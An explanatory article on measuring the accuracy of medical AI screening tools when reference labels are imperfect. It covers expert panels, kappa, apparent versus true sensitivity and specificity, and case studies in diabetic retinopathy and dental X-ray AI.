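# Validating AI Screening Tools Against Expert Diagnosis: Reference Labels, Neurologist Review and Prevalence

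## How accuracy is measured when the true diagnosis is uncertain

An AI screening tool takes in a scan, a recording or a set of clinical notes and flags patients who may have a particular disease. Some tools pick out patients for a specialist to see, and others sort a queue so that a doctor opens the urgent cases first. Developers, hospitals and regulators check how often the flags are right by running the tool on cases that have already been diagnosed. The procedure used to diagnose those cases is the reference standard, and its result for each case is the reference label. An accuracy figure therefore measures how well the tool's answers match the reference labels.

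If the question is whether a patient died within thirty days, the reference labels are close to the truth. For early dementia or a suspected seizure, the labels are usually the opinions of specialists, who are expensive and scarce and often disagree. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, point out that most conditions have no single error-free test. Many papers still call their labels "ground truth", but Olayinka (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, notes that the preferred term in current reporting guidance is "reference standard" wherever the labels can be uncertain. The name matters because errors in the labels (label noise) can lower or raise the measured accuracy.

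### The two-by-two table

*TRIAGE* (Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to evaluating diagnostic AI, gives the example of a screening test for a heart disorder in 1,000 people, 200 of whom have it.

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 100 | 260 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 700 | 740 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity and specificity are calculated from the columns. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disorder whom the test flags, 160 of 200, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the test does not flag, 700 of 800, or 87.5%. The predictive values are calculated from the rows. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the disorder, 160 of 260, or 61.5%. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged people who do not have it, 700 of 740, or 94.6%.

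A patient who has just been flagged cares about the PPV, and here nearly four flags in ten are false alarms. The program gets 86% of all answers right, but that figure is much less informative than it seems. Prevalence, the share of people in the group who have the disease, is only 20%, so a program that flagged nobody would be right 80% of the time.

Sensitivity is calculated only among diseased patients and specificity only among disease-free patients, so in principle neither changes with prevalence. Predictive values combine both groups, so they shift when the tool moves to a clinic with fewer diseased patients. This textbook rule assumes that each patient's true disease status is known, but most AI studies group patients by their reference labels, which can be wrong. Sensitivity and specificity measured against such labels are called apparent accuracy, and they do depend on prevalence.

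### Where the labels come from

The cheapest labels are the billing codes already in hospital computers, which cost a researcher almost nothing. But clerks and clinicians enter them for payment, and a code may record a suspicion that later tests ruled out. Written reports are somewhat better. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, describe how the radiologist's free-text report came to serve as the reference for large evaluations of imaging AI. Researchers used to extract the diagnosis from the text with keyword rules, but they increasingly use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In one study they cite, a version of GPT-4 agreed with experts on 95 to 98% of cancer findings in CT reports. Labels made this way combine the radiologist's errors with the extraction tool's, and a phrase like "possible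 pneumonia" has no correct yes-or-no label.

Having one specialist review every case afresh removes the extraction step, but the labels still depend on that specialist's judgment. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, uses the example of plasma cells in bone marrow, which doctors count to diagnose a blood cancer and which range gradually from normal to abnormal. A model trained on one annotator's labels learns where that annotator draws the boundary. One person's judgment can also change between readings. Olayinka reanalysed data in which five readers marked cell nuclei in breast-cancer slides twice, once unaided and once with an algorithm's suggestions. When Olayinka compared both rounds with the fixed output of a separate AI, about one reading in five switched between agreeing and disagreeing with it. Average agreement was 54.7% in both rounds because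 the switches cancelled out. The order of the rounds was not random, so the suggestions may not have caused the switching.

When several readers label a case independently, the answer most of them choose is called the majority label. Voting corrects a mistake made by one reader, but not one made by most of them. Gitau objects that it also hides which cases were borderline, because a two-to-one split and a unanimous verdict produce the same label.

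Adjudication goes further and settles a case by expert review, either through discussion to consensus or through a deciding reader. Kellerhuis, Jenniskens and colleagues (2025), in *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies*, collected 318 studies from 2012 to 2022 that relied on expert panels. Three or four experts judged each patient in 55% of the studies, and two or fewer did in 29%. The experts judged independently in a third of the studies and discussed every case as a panel in 27%. In another 11%, they first judged alone and then met to discuss the cases they disagreed on, and in 8% a further expert broke the tie. The remaining 21% did not report their method clearly. Only 5% of the studies recorded how uncertain the experts still were about each patient. Expert panels are common in AI research; the test was software in 97 of the studies, and 41 studies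 were from neurology. *The LEADING guideline* (2025) is a reporting standard for such panels, written because its developers judged that no established guideline covered them fully.

Panels also inflate a test's measured accuracy when their members see its result, because that result then influences the diagnosis the test is scored against. *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies* (Handels, Wolfs and colleagues, 2014) discusses this problem, known as incorporation bias, in dementia panels.

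*Drivers of bias in diagnostic test accuracy estimates when using expert panels* (2025) simulated panels in which experts estimated each patient's probability of disease from four imperfect tests. Panels of two, three and ten experts produced the same average error in the estimated accuracy of a new test, but the estimates improved when the four tests were more accurate. The new test's true sensitivity was 80%. Its estimated sensitivity ranged from 60.1% to 77.4% when the four tests were each 80% sensitive and specific, and from 48.5% to 73.4% when they were each 70% sensitive and specific. Adding experts cannot supply information that the tests lack. The simulation left out the discussion that takes place in real panels, where experts argue, persuade and defer to one another.

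The most expensive reference labels come from follow-up, in which researchers wait to see who develops the disease, and from tissue obtained by biopsy or autopsy. These give the most direct evidence of disease, although pathologists must still interpret the tissue and can disagree. The larger problem is that many patients never receive such a label. Doctors rarely biopsy a patient who looks well, and if the tool's own result affects who receives a reference label, the study will have verification bias. To save money, some researchers send only the cases where the test and reference disagree to another expert, then recalculate accuracy. This shortcut, called discrepant resolution, introduces its own bias.

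### Agreement beyond chance

Researchers who use several readers usually report how well the readers agreed. Raw agreement is a poor guide when a disease is rare, since two readers who answer "no" to almost everything will agree almost always. Cohen's kappa tries to subtract the agreement that chance alone would bring:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed share of cases on which the two readers agree. Pe is the share on which they would agree if each handed out the same number of "diseased" labels as before, but at random. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance. (Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more readers.)

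Here are three imaginary pairs of readers, each labelling 100 cases and each agreeing on 90. The ten disagreements split evenly, five each way.

| Both label diseased | Both label disease-free | Disagree | Pe | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 85 | 10 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 0.905 | −0.05 |

In the middle row, each reader labels ten cases diseased. If they labelled cases at random at that rate, they would agree on "diseased" in 1% of cases (0.1 × 0.1) and on "disease-free" in 81% (0.9 × 0.9), for a total of 82%. That leaves 18 percentage points for agreement above chance. The readers achieved eight of those points, so kappa is 8/18, or 0.44. The bottom row shows an extreme case, with high agreement and a negative kappa, which *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (2014) also works through.

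Kappa can fall even when the readers' accuracy stays the same. Suppose two readers each detect 90% of diseased cases and correctly clear 95% of the rest, and their errors are independent. When half the cases are diseased, the readers agree on 86% of cases and kappa is 0.72. When one case in twenty is diseased, they agree on 90%, but kappa is only 0.41. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017) traces the paradox to the prevalence of each outcome and the raters' sensitivity and specificity.

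Some statisticians conclude that kappa is the wrong tool for rare diseases. According to *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* (2024), kappa cannot account for agreement that comes from skill, and its model of readers who always guess is unrealistic. The criticism is fair, but the low kappa in the middle row is still informative. Of the 15 cases that at least one reader labelled diseased, both readers labelled only five diseased. Studies compute sensitivity from these cases, so anyone assessing a study would want the counts as well as the kappa. Without the counts, a kappa from a memory clinic cannot be compared with one from a general screening programme.

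Poor agreement between experts also affects measured accuracy. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* (2012) examines the common case in which experts interpret both the new test and the reference. If uncorrected, their unreliability lowers apparent sensitivity and specificity by amounts that depend on prevalence and kappa. Good agreement doesn't prove the labels are right, since colleagues with the same training can make the same mistake.

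### When the AI and the reference err independently

If nobody knew which 200 of the 1,000 people in the heart example had the disorder, a panel of cardiologists could supply the labels. A panel that recognised 90% of the diseased people and cleared 95% of the others would be doing well on a hard diagnosis. It would label 220 people "diseased", of whom 180 had the disorder and 40 did not.

The AI still has a true sensitivity of 80% and a true specificity of 87.5%. If its errors are independent of the panel's, it flags 144 of the 180 people the panel correctly diagnosed and 5 of the 40 the panel wrongly diagnosed. Its apparent sensitivity is therefore 149 out of 220, or 67.7%. Of the people the panel cleared, the AI leaves unflagged 665 of the 760 who were cleared correctly and 4 of the 20 whose condition was missed. Its apparent specificity is therefore 669 out of 780, or 85.8%. The panel's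 errors lower the AI's apparent sensitivity by about twelve points and its apparent specificity by less than two.

Let p stand for prevalence, Se and Sp for the AI's true sensitivity and specificity, and SeR and SpR for those of the reference. The steps just taken become

Apparent sensitivity = [p·Se·SeR + (1−p)(1−Sp)(1−SpR)] / [p·SeR + (1−p)(1−SpR)]

Apparent specificity = [(1−p)·Sp·SpR + p(1−Se)(1−SeR)] / [(1−p)·SpR + p(1−SeR)]

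The denominator of the first fraction counts everyone labeled "diseased", whether or not the label is correct. The numerator counts those among them whom the AI flags: diseased people whom both the reference and the AI identify, plus disease-free people whom both wrongly call diseased. The second fraction does the same for the label "disease-free". Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, derives both fractions from patient counts. Both assume conditional independence, which means that the AI is equally likely to miss a person with the disease whether or not the reference misses them, and equally likely to flag a person without the disease whether or not the reference does.

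The first formula can be written as a weighted average, in which apparent sensitivity equals V·Se + (1−V)(1−Sp) and V is the reference's positive predictive value, the share of its "diseased" labels that are right. In the example V is 180/220, or 82%, so 18% of the people on whom the study measures "sensitivity" are healthy, and the AI correctly classifies most of them as negative. Any useful test flags diseased people more often than healthy ones, so including the healthy ones lowers the average. As the disease gets rarer, V falls, and apparent sensitivity falls with it.

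Errors in the reference labels can make even a perfect AI appear to miss cases, especially when prevalence is low. For example, in 1,000 people at 50% prevalence, a reference with 100% sensitivity and 95% specificity labels 500 people correctly as diseased and 25 wrongly. The AI flags only the 500, so its apparent sensitivity is 500/525, or about 95%. At 10% prevalence, the reference labels 100 people correctly as diseased and 45 wrongly, and the AI's apparent sensitivity falls to 100/145, or 69%. If the reference's specificity is only 90%, the wrong labels rise to 90 and apparent sensitivity falls to 100/190, or about 53%. Apparent specificity stays at 100% throughout because the reference never labels a diseased patient as disease-free.

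Chavoshi and colleagues studied the same relation in a simulation where a language model supplied the reference labels. They generated 10,000 synthetic cases at prevalences of 10, 30, 70 and 90%, varied the labeller's sensitivity and specificity from 90 to 100% in one-point steps, and scored simulated diagnostic models against the resulting labels. At 10% prevalence, a perfect model's apparent sensitivity fell to about 53% when label specificity was 90%, while its apparent specificity stayed above 98%. At 30% prevalence, its apparent sensitivity never fell below 79.4%. At 90% prevalence the pattern reversed, and labels with 90% sensitivity cut apparent specificity to about 53%.

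This paper's abstract reports a measured sensitivity of 53% for labels with 95% specificity, but its results section reports that figure for labels with 90% specificity. The results section matches the formula, which gives a sensitivity of 69% at 95% specificity. Quoting the abstract therefore overstates the lost sensitivity by half, as 47 points instead of 31.

The simulation also covered imperfect models. For each setting, Chavoshi and colleagues calculated best and worst bounds on the model's apparent performance by assuming the most and least overlap possible between the model's answers and the labeller's. They then ran 5,000 random trials. For a model with 95% sensitivity and specificity at 10% prevalence, the gap between the bounds was widest, at 37 points, when the labels had 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. In that setting, the labeller marks 1,350 of the 10,000 cases as diseased.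 The model might flag all 1,350 of them or as few as 850, so its apparent sensitivity could be anywhere from 63% to 100%. If the model and labeller make errors independently, it is 65%, close to the lower bound. Chavoshi and colleagues conclude from the trials that underestimation is the likely outcome. That conclusion holds under the trials' assumption of independent errors, which they list among their limitations.

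If the reference's accuracy is known, a researcher can use the formulas in reverse to estimate a test's true accuracy from its apparent accuracy. Sherwin wanted to do this for a brain scan used in suspected dementia with Lewy bodies. The trial had scored the scan against clinical criteria with a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 95%. If half the patients had the disease, even a perfect scan would appear 94% sensitive and 85% specific against these criteria.

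Sherwin's worked example of the correction uses 110 invented patients and a test with an apparent sensitivity of 76% and an apparent specificity of 80%. If the reference is 90% sensitive and 85% specific, the test's corrected sensitivity is 91% and its corrected specificity is 86%. If the reference is instead 75% sensitive and 90% specific, the corrected sensitivity is 85%. Sherwin gives the corrected specificity as 100%, but his formula yields 101.5%, which is impossible. The assumed sensitivity of the reference differs by only 15 points between the two cases, and its specificity by only 5. An impossible result shows that the assumptions don't fit the data, but a wrong result within the possible range would give no such indication.

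### When the AI and the reference share errors

The problems described so far make the AI look less accurate than it is. It looks more accurate than it is when it tends to be wrong about the same patients as the reference, because each shared mistake counts as a correct answer.

In the heart example, the panel makes 60 mistakes: it misses 20 patients and wrongly diagnoses 40 people who don't have the condition. If the AI's errors are independent of the panel's, it repeats nine of these mistakes. If it repeats more while its true sensitivity and specificity stay the same, each additional shared mistake adds one apparent true positive and one apparent true negative.

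| Panel mistakes that the AI repeats | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 60 | 63.6% | 84.6% |
| 9 of 60 (independent errors) | 67.7% | 85.8% |
| 36 of 60 | 80.0% | 89.2% |
| 60 of 60 | 90.9% | 92.3% |
| True values | 80.0% | 87.5% |

With more than 36 shared mistakes, both figures are higher than the true values. With 60, the AI's measured sensitivity is 11 percentage points too high, and nobody could detect the error from the study alone.

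The best-case bound in the simulation by Chavoshi and colleagues shows how far a model's apparent accuracy can rise when it shares errors with the reference labels, but the paper's illustration understates the effect on sensitivity. The example uses 10,000 cases at 30% prevalence, labels with 90% sensitivity and specificity, and a model with 80% of each. When the errors overlap as much as possible, the model flags 3,100 of the 3,400 cases labelled diseased, an apparent sensitivity of 91.2%, and leaves unflagged 5,900 of the 6,600 labelled disease-free, an apparent specificity of 89.4%. The illustration gives 81.6% and 95.2%, but these are predictive values, calculated by dividing by the model's 3,800 flagged and 6,200 unflagged cases. By the paper's own definition of sensitivity, shared errors can raise this model's result eleven points above its true 80%, while the printed figure implies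 a rise of less than two.

Shared errors add p·c₁ + (1−p)·c₀ to the numerator of each fraction in the general formula. Here c₁ is the covariance between the AI's and the reference's results among diseased people, which is how much more often both are positive than Se·SeR predicts. The term c₀ is the corresponding covariance among disease-free people. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (2015) contains a constructed example. Prevalence is 20%, and the reference test detects only half of infections but never gives a false positive. A new test with a true sensitivity of 80% also has an apparent sensitivity of 80% if the errors are independent. If the two tests have a correlation of 0.4 among infected people, c₁ is 0.08 and apparent sensitivity rises to (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.08) / 0.5, or 96%, so the new test appears to miss 4% of infections when it actually misses 20%.

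Two tests can share errors for ordinary reasons. Two blood tests for prostate-specific antigen can both miss a cancer in an obese man because obesity can lower the level of the protein they measure, a problem that a biopsy does not have. Similarly, an AI and a radiologist can make the same error when they read the same blurred image. There is evidence of such shared errors in mammography. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites work in which the lesions that radiologists found hard were also hard for AI, and *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) reports that statistical models with correlated AI and radiologist results fit mammography data better than models that assume independence. When a language model writes the labels used to test another language model, the two may also share errors. High accuracy in both does not make their errors independent, according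 to *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026), and errors are more likely to coincide within one model family.

An AI that learns from a dataset's labels can also learn the labellers' habits, including their mistakes, and then score well on test cases that the same people labelled. This is plausible, but one recent study that looked for the effect in real images did not find it. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 high-school students label 50 knee X-rays for arthritis, with and without help from an AI trained on labels from the same public collection. Measured against the collection's labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% without the AI to 65.3% with it. A new panel of one radiologist and two trainees then regraded the images and called 23 of the 50 indeterminate. On the other 27,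 the gain was smaller, from 78.4% to 80.8%, and was not distinguishable from chance in the main analysis.

If the AI had learned the collection's labeling mistakes, it should have matched the old labels most often where the new panel rejected them. It matched them on 17 of those 28 images (61%), compared with 18 of the 22 (82%) where the panel agreed with the old label. This doesn't suggest a shared bias, but it isn't strong evidence against one either, because Baltay and colleagues had selected the images to include a fixed, nearly even mix of the AI's misses and false alarms. The new panel was also an uncertain standard, since its members' independent grades on the five-point scale agreed only slightly (kappa = 0.18).

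Corrections like Sherwin's do not solve the problem of errors shared by the AI and the reference. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (2021) compared several correction methods on simulated data in which the errors of test and reference depended on each other, and all of them performed poorly. Such data have more unknowns than the results can determine. A two-by-two table of AI results against reference labels has four cells, only three of which can vary freely once the total is fixed. But there are seven unknowns: prevalence, the sensitivity and specificity of the AI, the sensitivity and specificity of the reference, and the covariance between their errors in people with the disease and in people without it. At least four of these must come from outside the table, and a larger sample of the same kind does not provide any of them. A reference whose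 errors have different causes from the AI's, such as tissue examination when the AI reads scans, can provide some.

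## Diabetic eye disease: majority vote, discussion to consensus, and better imaging

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, is a leading cause of blindness among adults of working age. Treatment works best early, so most guidelines recommend a yearly check. In a typical screening programme, a technician photographs the retina and a trained reader grades the disease as absent, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. Patients go to an eye specialist if they have moderate or worse disease, or signs of macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. Disease that meets either criterion is called "referable", and most AI tools for the eye are designed to detect it.

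The lower grades depend on very small marks. Microaneurysms, pinpoint bulges in the finest vessels, may be the only sign of mild disease, and a small haemorrhage can look almost identical. When a single red dot is the only mark on a retina, the patient has mild disease if the dot is a microaneurysm, moderate disease if it is a haemorrhage, and no disease if it is dust on the camera lens. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier studies in which kappa between graders ranged from 0.40 to 0.65.

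### Google's 2016 model and the majority vote

The best-known early model came from Google. In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network on 128,175 retinal photographs. Each photograph had three to seven grades from a pool of 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees. For the test sets, the researchers invited the ophthalmologists who had agreed most often with their own earlier grades. Eight of them graded 9,963 photographs from American screening sites, and seven graded 1,748 from French hospitals, all without seeing each other's grades. An image counted as referable if at least half of its graders judged it so, so a four-to-four split counted as referable.

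The model gives each image a score between 0 and 1, and its developers choose the threshold above which it flags a patient. The area under the curve (AUC) sums up its performance over all thresholds. It equals the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen diseased image above a randomly chosen disease-free one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Google's model had an AUC of 0.991 on the American images and 0.990 on the French ones. It was 97.5% sensitive and 93.4% specific on the American set at a threshold chosen for high sensitivity.

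Choosing self-consistent graders makes the labels stable but not necessarily accurate, because a grader can consistently overlook faint microaneurysms. With a majority vote, if five of the eight graders overlook a lesion, the three who noticed it have no chance to point it out to the others.

### Discussion to consensus

Krause and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2016 model, measured how much such a discussion changes the grades. Three retinal specialists, ophthalmologists with further training in the retina, graded 1,958 photographs from about 1,000 people. They first worked independently, then reviewed every image with any disagreement, partly in their own time and partly in live sessions, until all three accepted one grade. Three general ophthalmologists, who took no part in the discussions, graded the same photographs for comparison.

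The specialists graded 210 of the 1,813 fully gradable images as moderate or worse disease by consensus. Their consensus was the reference standard, and the readers compared with it as follows.

| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Each retinal specialist alone | 74.4–82.1% | 99.1–99.3% |
| Majority of the three specialists | 88.1% | 99.4% |
| Each ophthalmologist alone | 74.9–76.4% | 97.5–99.1% |
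| Majority of the three ophthalmologists | 83.8% | 98.1% |

Voting helped, but the specialists' majority vote still missed 25 of the 210 images and graded 22 of those as having no retinopathy. Discussion raised the grade of 97 images and lowered it for only 16, which is what one would expect if a single reader often spots a small lesion and shows it to the other two. The gap was widest for mild disease. Of the 125 images that the panel finally called mild, the majority vote had called 58 healthy.

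The ophthalmologists' majority vote differed from the consensus on 193 images, and a retinal specialist assigned a likely cause to each. Missed microaneurysms accounted for 69 (36%). Another 39 (20%) involved disagreement over an artefact, such as a dust spot, and 30 (16%) over whether a lesion was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage. Dust and lens marks recur in the same place from image to image, so a reader who recognises one can correct a whole series.

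A model that reproduced the consensus exactly would make no mistakes by the better standard, but these counts show that it would appear to miss cases if scored against majority labels. The specialists' majority vote labels 195 images as moderate or worse, and 185 of these are also moderate or worse by consensus, so the model's apparent sensitivity would be 185/195, or 95%. The ophthalmologists' majority vote labels 207 images that way, but only 176 of these are moderate or worse by consensus, so the model's apparent sensitivity would be 85%.

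The consensus also has weaknesses. The specialists discussed only the images on which they disagreed, so the labels omit any lesion that all three overlooked. Their individual scores are somewhat inflated because each specialist helped decide the grades they were scored against.

Some of the improvement came from agreeing on definitions. The specialists found at the start that they drew the boundaries between grades in different places, and the written scale was not always clear enough to resolve the differences. For example, an image with many haemorrhages might be graded moderate or severe. For macular oedema, some specialists counted fatty deposits within two disc diameters of the centre, although the protocol specified one. They agreed on sharper rules as they went, and said afterwards that they had worked more precisely than doctors usually do in the clinic. Other specialists might have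 agreed on different rules, so the choice of panel members can change a result.

### A small set of better labels

Having three specialists discuss all 1.6 million training images would have been too expensive. Krause and colleagues obtained consensus grades for 3,737 images, about 0.22% of the number used for training, and kept them as a tuning set. Training sets a network's weights. Developers then use the tuning set to choose between versions of the network, for instance when deciding what image resolution to use or when to stop training. A few thousand labels are enough for this, but they have to be accurate, because errors can hide which version is better.

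The measured benefit of higher image resolution depended on the reference labels. The 2016 model used images 299 pixels wide, in which a microaneurysm could fill one pixel or less. At 779 pixels wide, it fills about seven. When the team scored detection of mild or worse disease against majority labels, sharper images improved the AUC by less than 0.01. Against consensus labels, the AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.984. Sharper images mainly help detect tiny lesions, which the majority tended to miss, so scoring against majority labels probably counted some correct detections as false alarms.

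*Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards* (2018), the journal version, reports that the AUC for moderate or worse disease rose from 0.934 to 0.986, meaning that the chance of ranking an image with disease this severe below one without it fell from 6.6% to 1.4%. The paper attributes this gain to the adjudicated tuning set and the higher-resolution images, but the new model also had a newer network design and more than ten times as many training images. The 2017 preprint gives a starting AUC of 0.942 and reports that higher-resolution images alone raised the original model's AUC to 0.960. Neither version compares models that differ only in their tuning labels, so the results can't show how much of the gain came from adjudication.

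The developers set the final model's threshold low to suit screening. At that threshold, the model was 97.1% sensitive and 92.3% specific. It missed six of the 210 referable images and raised 123 false alarms, 75 of them on eyes with mild disease. The individual readers missed about a fifth to a quarter of the referable images but raised far fewer false alarms. The low threshold explains most of that difference.

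### Consensus without a meeting

Live sessions require three specialists to be free at the same time. Ali, Basham and colleagues (2019), in *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, tested whether specialists could reach the same grades without meeting. Five panels of three retinal specialists graded the same 499 photographs. One panel adjudicated in person, as in the earlier Google work. The other four used an online tool, in which each specialist first graded the images alone at a convenient time. If their grades for an image differed, the tool passed it from one specialist to the next until they resolved the disagreement.

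Two of the remote panels recorded only overall severity. The other two also used a rubric that broke the grade down into the features behind it. Weighted kappa for agreement with the in-person panel was 0.948 and 0.943 for the panels without the rubric and 0.921 and 0.963 for those with it.

The main drawback of this method is that each further round takes more of the specialists' time. Panels that used the rubric needed significantly fewer rounds, probably because a specialist who sees that a colleague has recorded a haemorrhage knows where to look, but can't work that out from a grade of "moderate" alone. The rubric had no clear effect on agreement, as its two panels had the highest and the lowest kappa. With two panels per method, any small effect would be hard to separate from differences between panel members.

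Quadratically weighted kappa can be this high even when specialists disagree about which patients to refer, because it penalises each disagreement by the square of its distance on the scale. On a five-grade scale, confusing mild with moderate disease counts one-sixteenth as much as confusing no disease with proliferative disease, even though the boundary between mild and moderate decides who gets referred. In the study by Krause and colleagues, the specialists' majority vote had a weighted kappa of 0.91 against the consensus but missed 12% of referable images. The remote panels show that specialists don't need to meet, but a researcher who wants to use their labels for a referral tool would also need to know how well they agreed on which images were referable.

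### Better imaging: the IDx-DR trial

Discussion helps readers notice what is in a photograph. But an ordinary retinal photograph can leave out swelling because it is flat, and lesions further from the centre because it covers only the central retina. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested an AI called IDx-DR against labels made with better equipment than the AI had.

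Between January and July 2017, ten American primary care practices enrolled 900 people who had diabetes and no known retinopathy. Practice staff who had never photographed an eye received four hours of training and took two pictures of each eye for the AI. A certified photographer then dilated the patient's pupils and took four wide-angle stereo pairs of each eye, which showed depth and covered more than twice as much of the retina as the AI's pictures. The photographer also made an optical coherence tomography (OCT) scan, which uses light to measure the thickness of the retina. Three experienced readers at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded the stereo photographs on a detailed research scale, without seeing the AI's results. The majority grade became the label, as in Google's 2016 study, but the readers in this trial had much better pictures.

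Of the 900 participants, 819 had both a usable AI result and a complete reference grade. The main analysis used the labels from the stereo photographs.

| | More than mild disease | No or mild disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Not flagged | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

The observed sensitivity was 87.4% and specificity 89.5%. The headline figures, from a statistical model, are 87.2% and 90.7%, both above the trial's targets of 85% and 82.5%. Partly on this evidence, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR in 2018. It was the first AI in any field of medicine that the agency allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician also reading the image.

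The two specificity figures differ because one is corrected for enrichment. To find enough people with disease, the trial switched midway to recruiting patients with poorly controlled blood sugar, as its protocol allowed. Of the 319 participants recruited this way, 101 (32%) had more than mild disease, compared with 97 of the other 500 (19%). A higher share of diseased patients does not by itself change specificity, but those in the enriched group without more than mild disease may also have been unusual. For instance, more of them may have had mild retinopathy that the AI could mistake for something worse. Abràmoff and colleagues therefore included enrichment in a regression and reported the predicted specificity for patients recruited in the ordinary way. The correction is small and implies a specificity of roughly 87% in the enriched group and 91% in the rest.

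They had planned no such correction for sensitivity, because enrichment was meant to bring in more severe cases. Severe disease is easier to detect, so the 87.2% sensitivity could be slightly too high for an ordinary clinic, although blood sugar had no significant effect on sensitivity in their analysis. Missing labels matter more, because forty participants had no completed reference grade, and sensitivity would have been 80.7% if the AI had been wrong about all of them.

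An almost identical version of the AI had earlier reached 97% sensitivity in a laboratory test, where experts made the labels from the same flat photographs that the AI analysed. Abràmoff and colleagues give three likely causes for the ten-point drop in the trial: the wider stereo photographs, the better image quality that professional photographers achieved, and the recruitment of ordinary clinic patients instead of a selected collection. Only the first two concern the reference labels, and the trial cannot separate the effects of the three.

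The OCT scans show more directly what photographs miss. They showed swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 participants, but the reading centre had identified macular oedema from the stereo photographs in only six of them. Readers also diagnosed oedema from the photographs in 23 people whose scans did not meet the OCT definition. Not all of these are mistakes, because the photographic definition also includes swelling near the centre. The AI flagged 16 of the 19 participants with central swelling on OCT, perhaps because of other lesions in the same eyes. When Abràmoff and colleagues added the OCT findings to the reference standard, the AI's sensitivity fell only slightly, from 87.2% to 85.9%.

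### How much same-image labels can hide

Nobody checks retinal screening photographs against tissue samples, but dental researchers have compared X-rays with tissue from cadavers, much as pathologists check dementia diagnoses at autopsy. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, use these comparisons to ask what the reported accuracy of dental AI means. Apical periodontitis is inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root, and it can destroy bone there without showing on an X-ray.

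In the cited cadaver study, several readers examined X-rays of 86 roots without knowing what the tissue showed. A single film X-ray revealed 16% of the lesions that the tissue confirmed, a single digital X-ray revealed 27%, and digital X-rays from two angles revealed 38%. Cone-beam CT, a three-dimensional scan, revealed 89%. The X-rays mostly missed small lesions and those deep in spongy bone.

Alkhattab and Bokhary then reviewed 44 studies of AI for this disease. In 33 of them, the reference label was a human reading of the same image that the AI had analysed. Only six used an independent reference suited to detecting current disease, which was cone-beam CT in five studies and tissue in one. None of the 11 studies whose AI analysed CT scans had a fully independent reference, so better scans did not solve the problem. This was a narrative review whose search was not designed to find every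 study, so these proportions may not hold for the whole field.

Suppose one of these AIs has an apparent sensitivity of 95% and an apparent specificity of 98% against a human reading of the same X-ray. Of 1,000 roots with disease, the reader identifies 270 if the cadaver figure for a single digital X-ray applies. The AI flags 95% of those, or about 256. The reader has labelled the other 730 healthy, and if the AI treats them like any other root with that label, it flags 2% of them, or about 15. It therefore finds 271 of the 1,000 diseased roots, a true sensitivity of 27%. Alkhattab and Bokhary write this calculation as

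True sensitivity = Se_AI·Se_H + (1 − Sp_AI)(1 − Se_H)

where Se_AI and Sp_AI are the AI's apparent sensitivity and specificity and Se_H is the human reader's true sensitivity. The result depends almost entirely on the reader.

| Source of the reader's sensitivity | Reader's sensitivity | AI's true sensitivity if its apparent sensitivity is 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Single film X-ray, against tissue | 16% | 17% |
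| Single digital X-ray, against tissue | 27% | 27% |
| Digital X-rays from two angles, against tissue | 38% | 37% |
| X-rays of living patients, against cone-beam CT | 55% | 53% |

The formula assumes that disease affects the AI's answer only through signs that a reader would also label. A real AI might detect some of the lesions that readers miss, and how much this could raise its true sensitivity depends on how common the disease is. Suppose the reader misses 730 of 1,000 diseased roots and never labels a healthy root as diseased. If there are 5,000 roots in total, the AI flags about 95 that the reader called healthy. Even if all 95 are diseased, its true sensitivity is only 35%. If there are 100,000 roots, the AI flags nearly 2,000 that the reader called healthy. These could include all 730 that the reader missed, so its true sensitivity could be as high as 99%. Nobody can tell from the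 same-image labels which of these is closer to the truth.

Studies have tested one family of commercial dental AI against both kinds of reference. Its sensitivity was 92.3% against two people's readings of the same X-rays in a study of 60 teeth, and 47.9% against cone-beam CT in a study of 339 teeth. In the second study, clinicians reading the X-rays reached 65.3%. The studies also differed in their patients and design, so the reference labels may not explain the whole difference in the AI's sensitivity.

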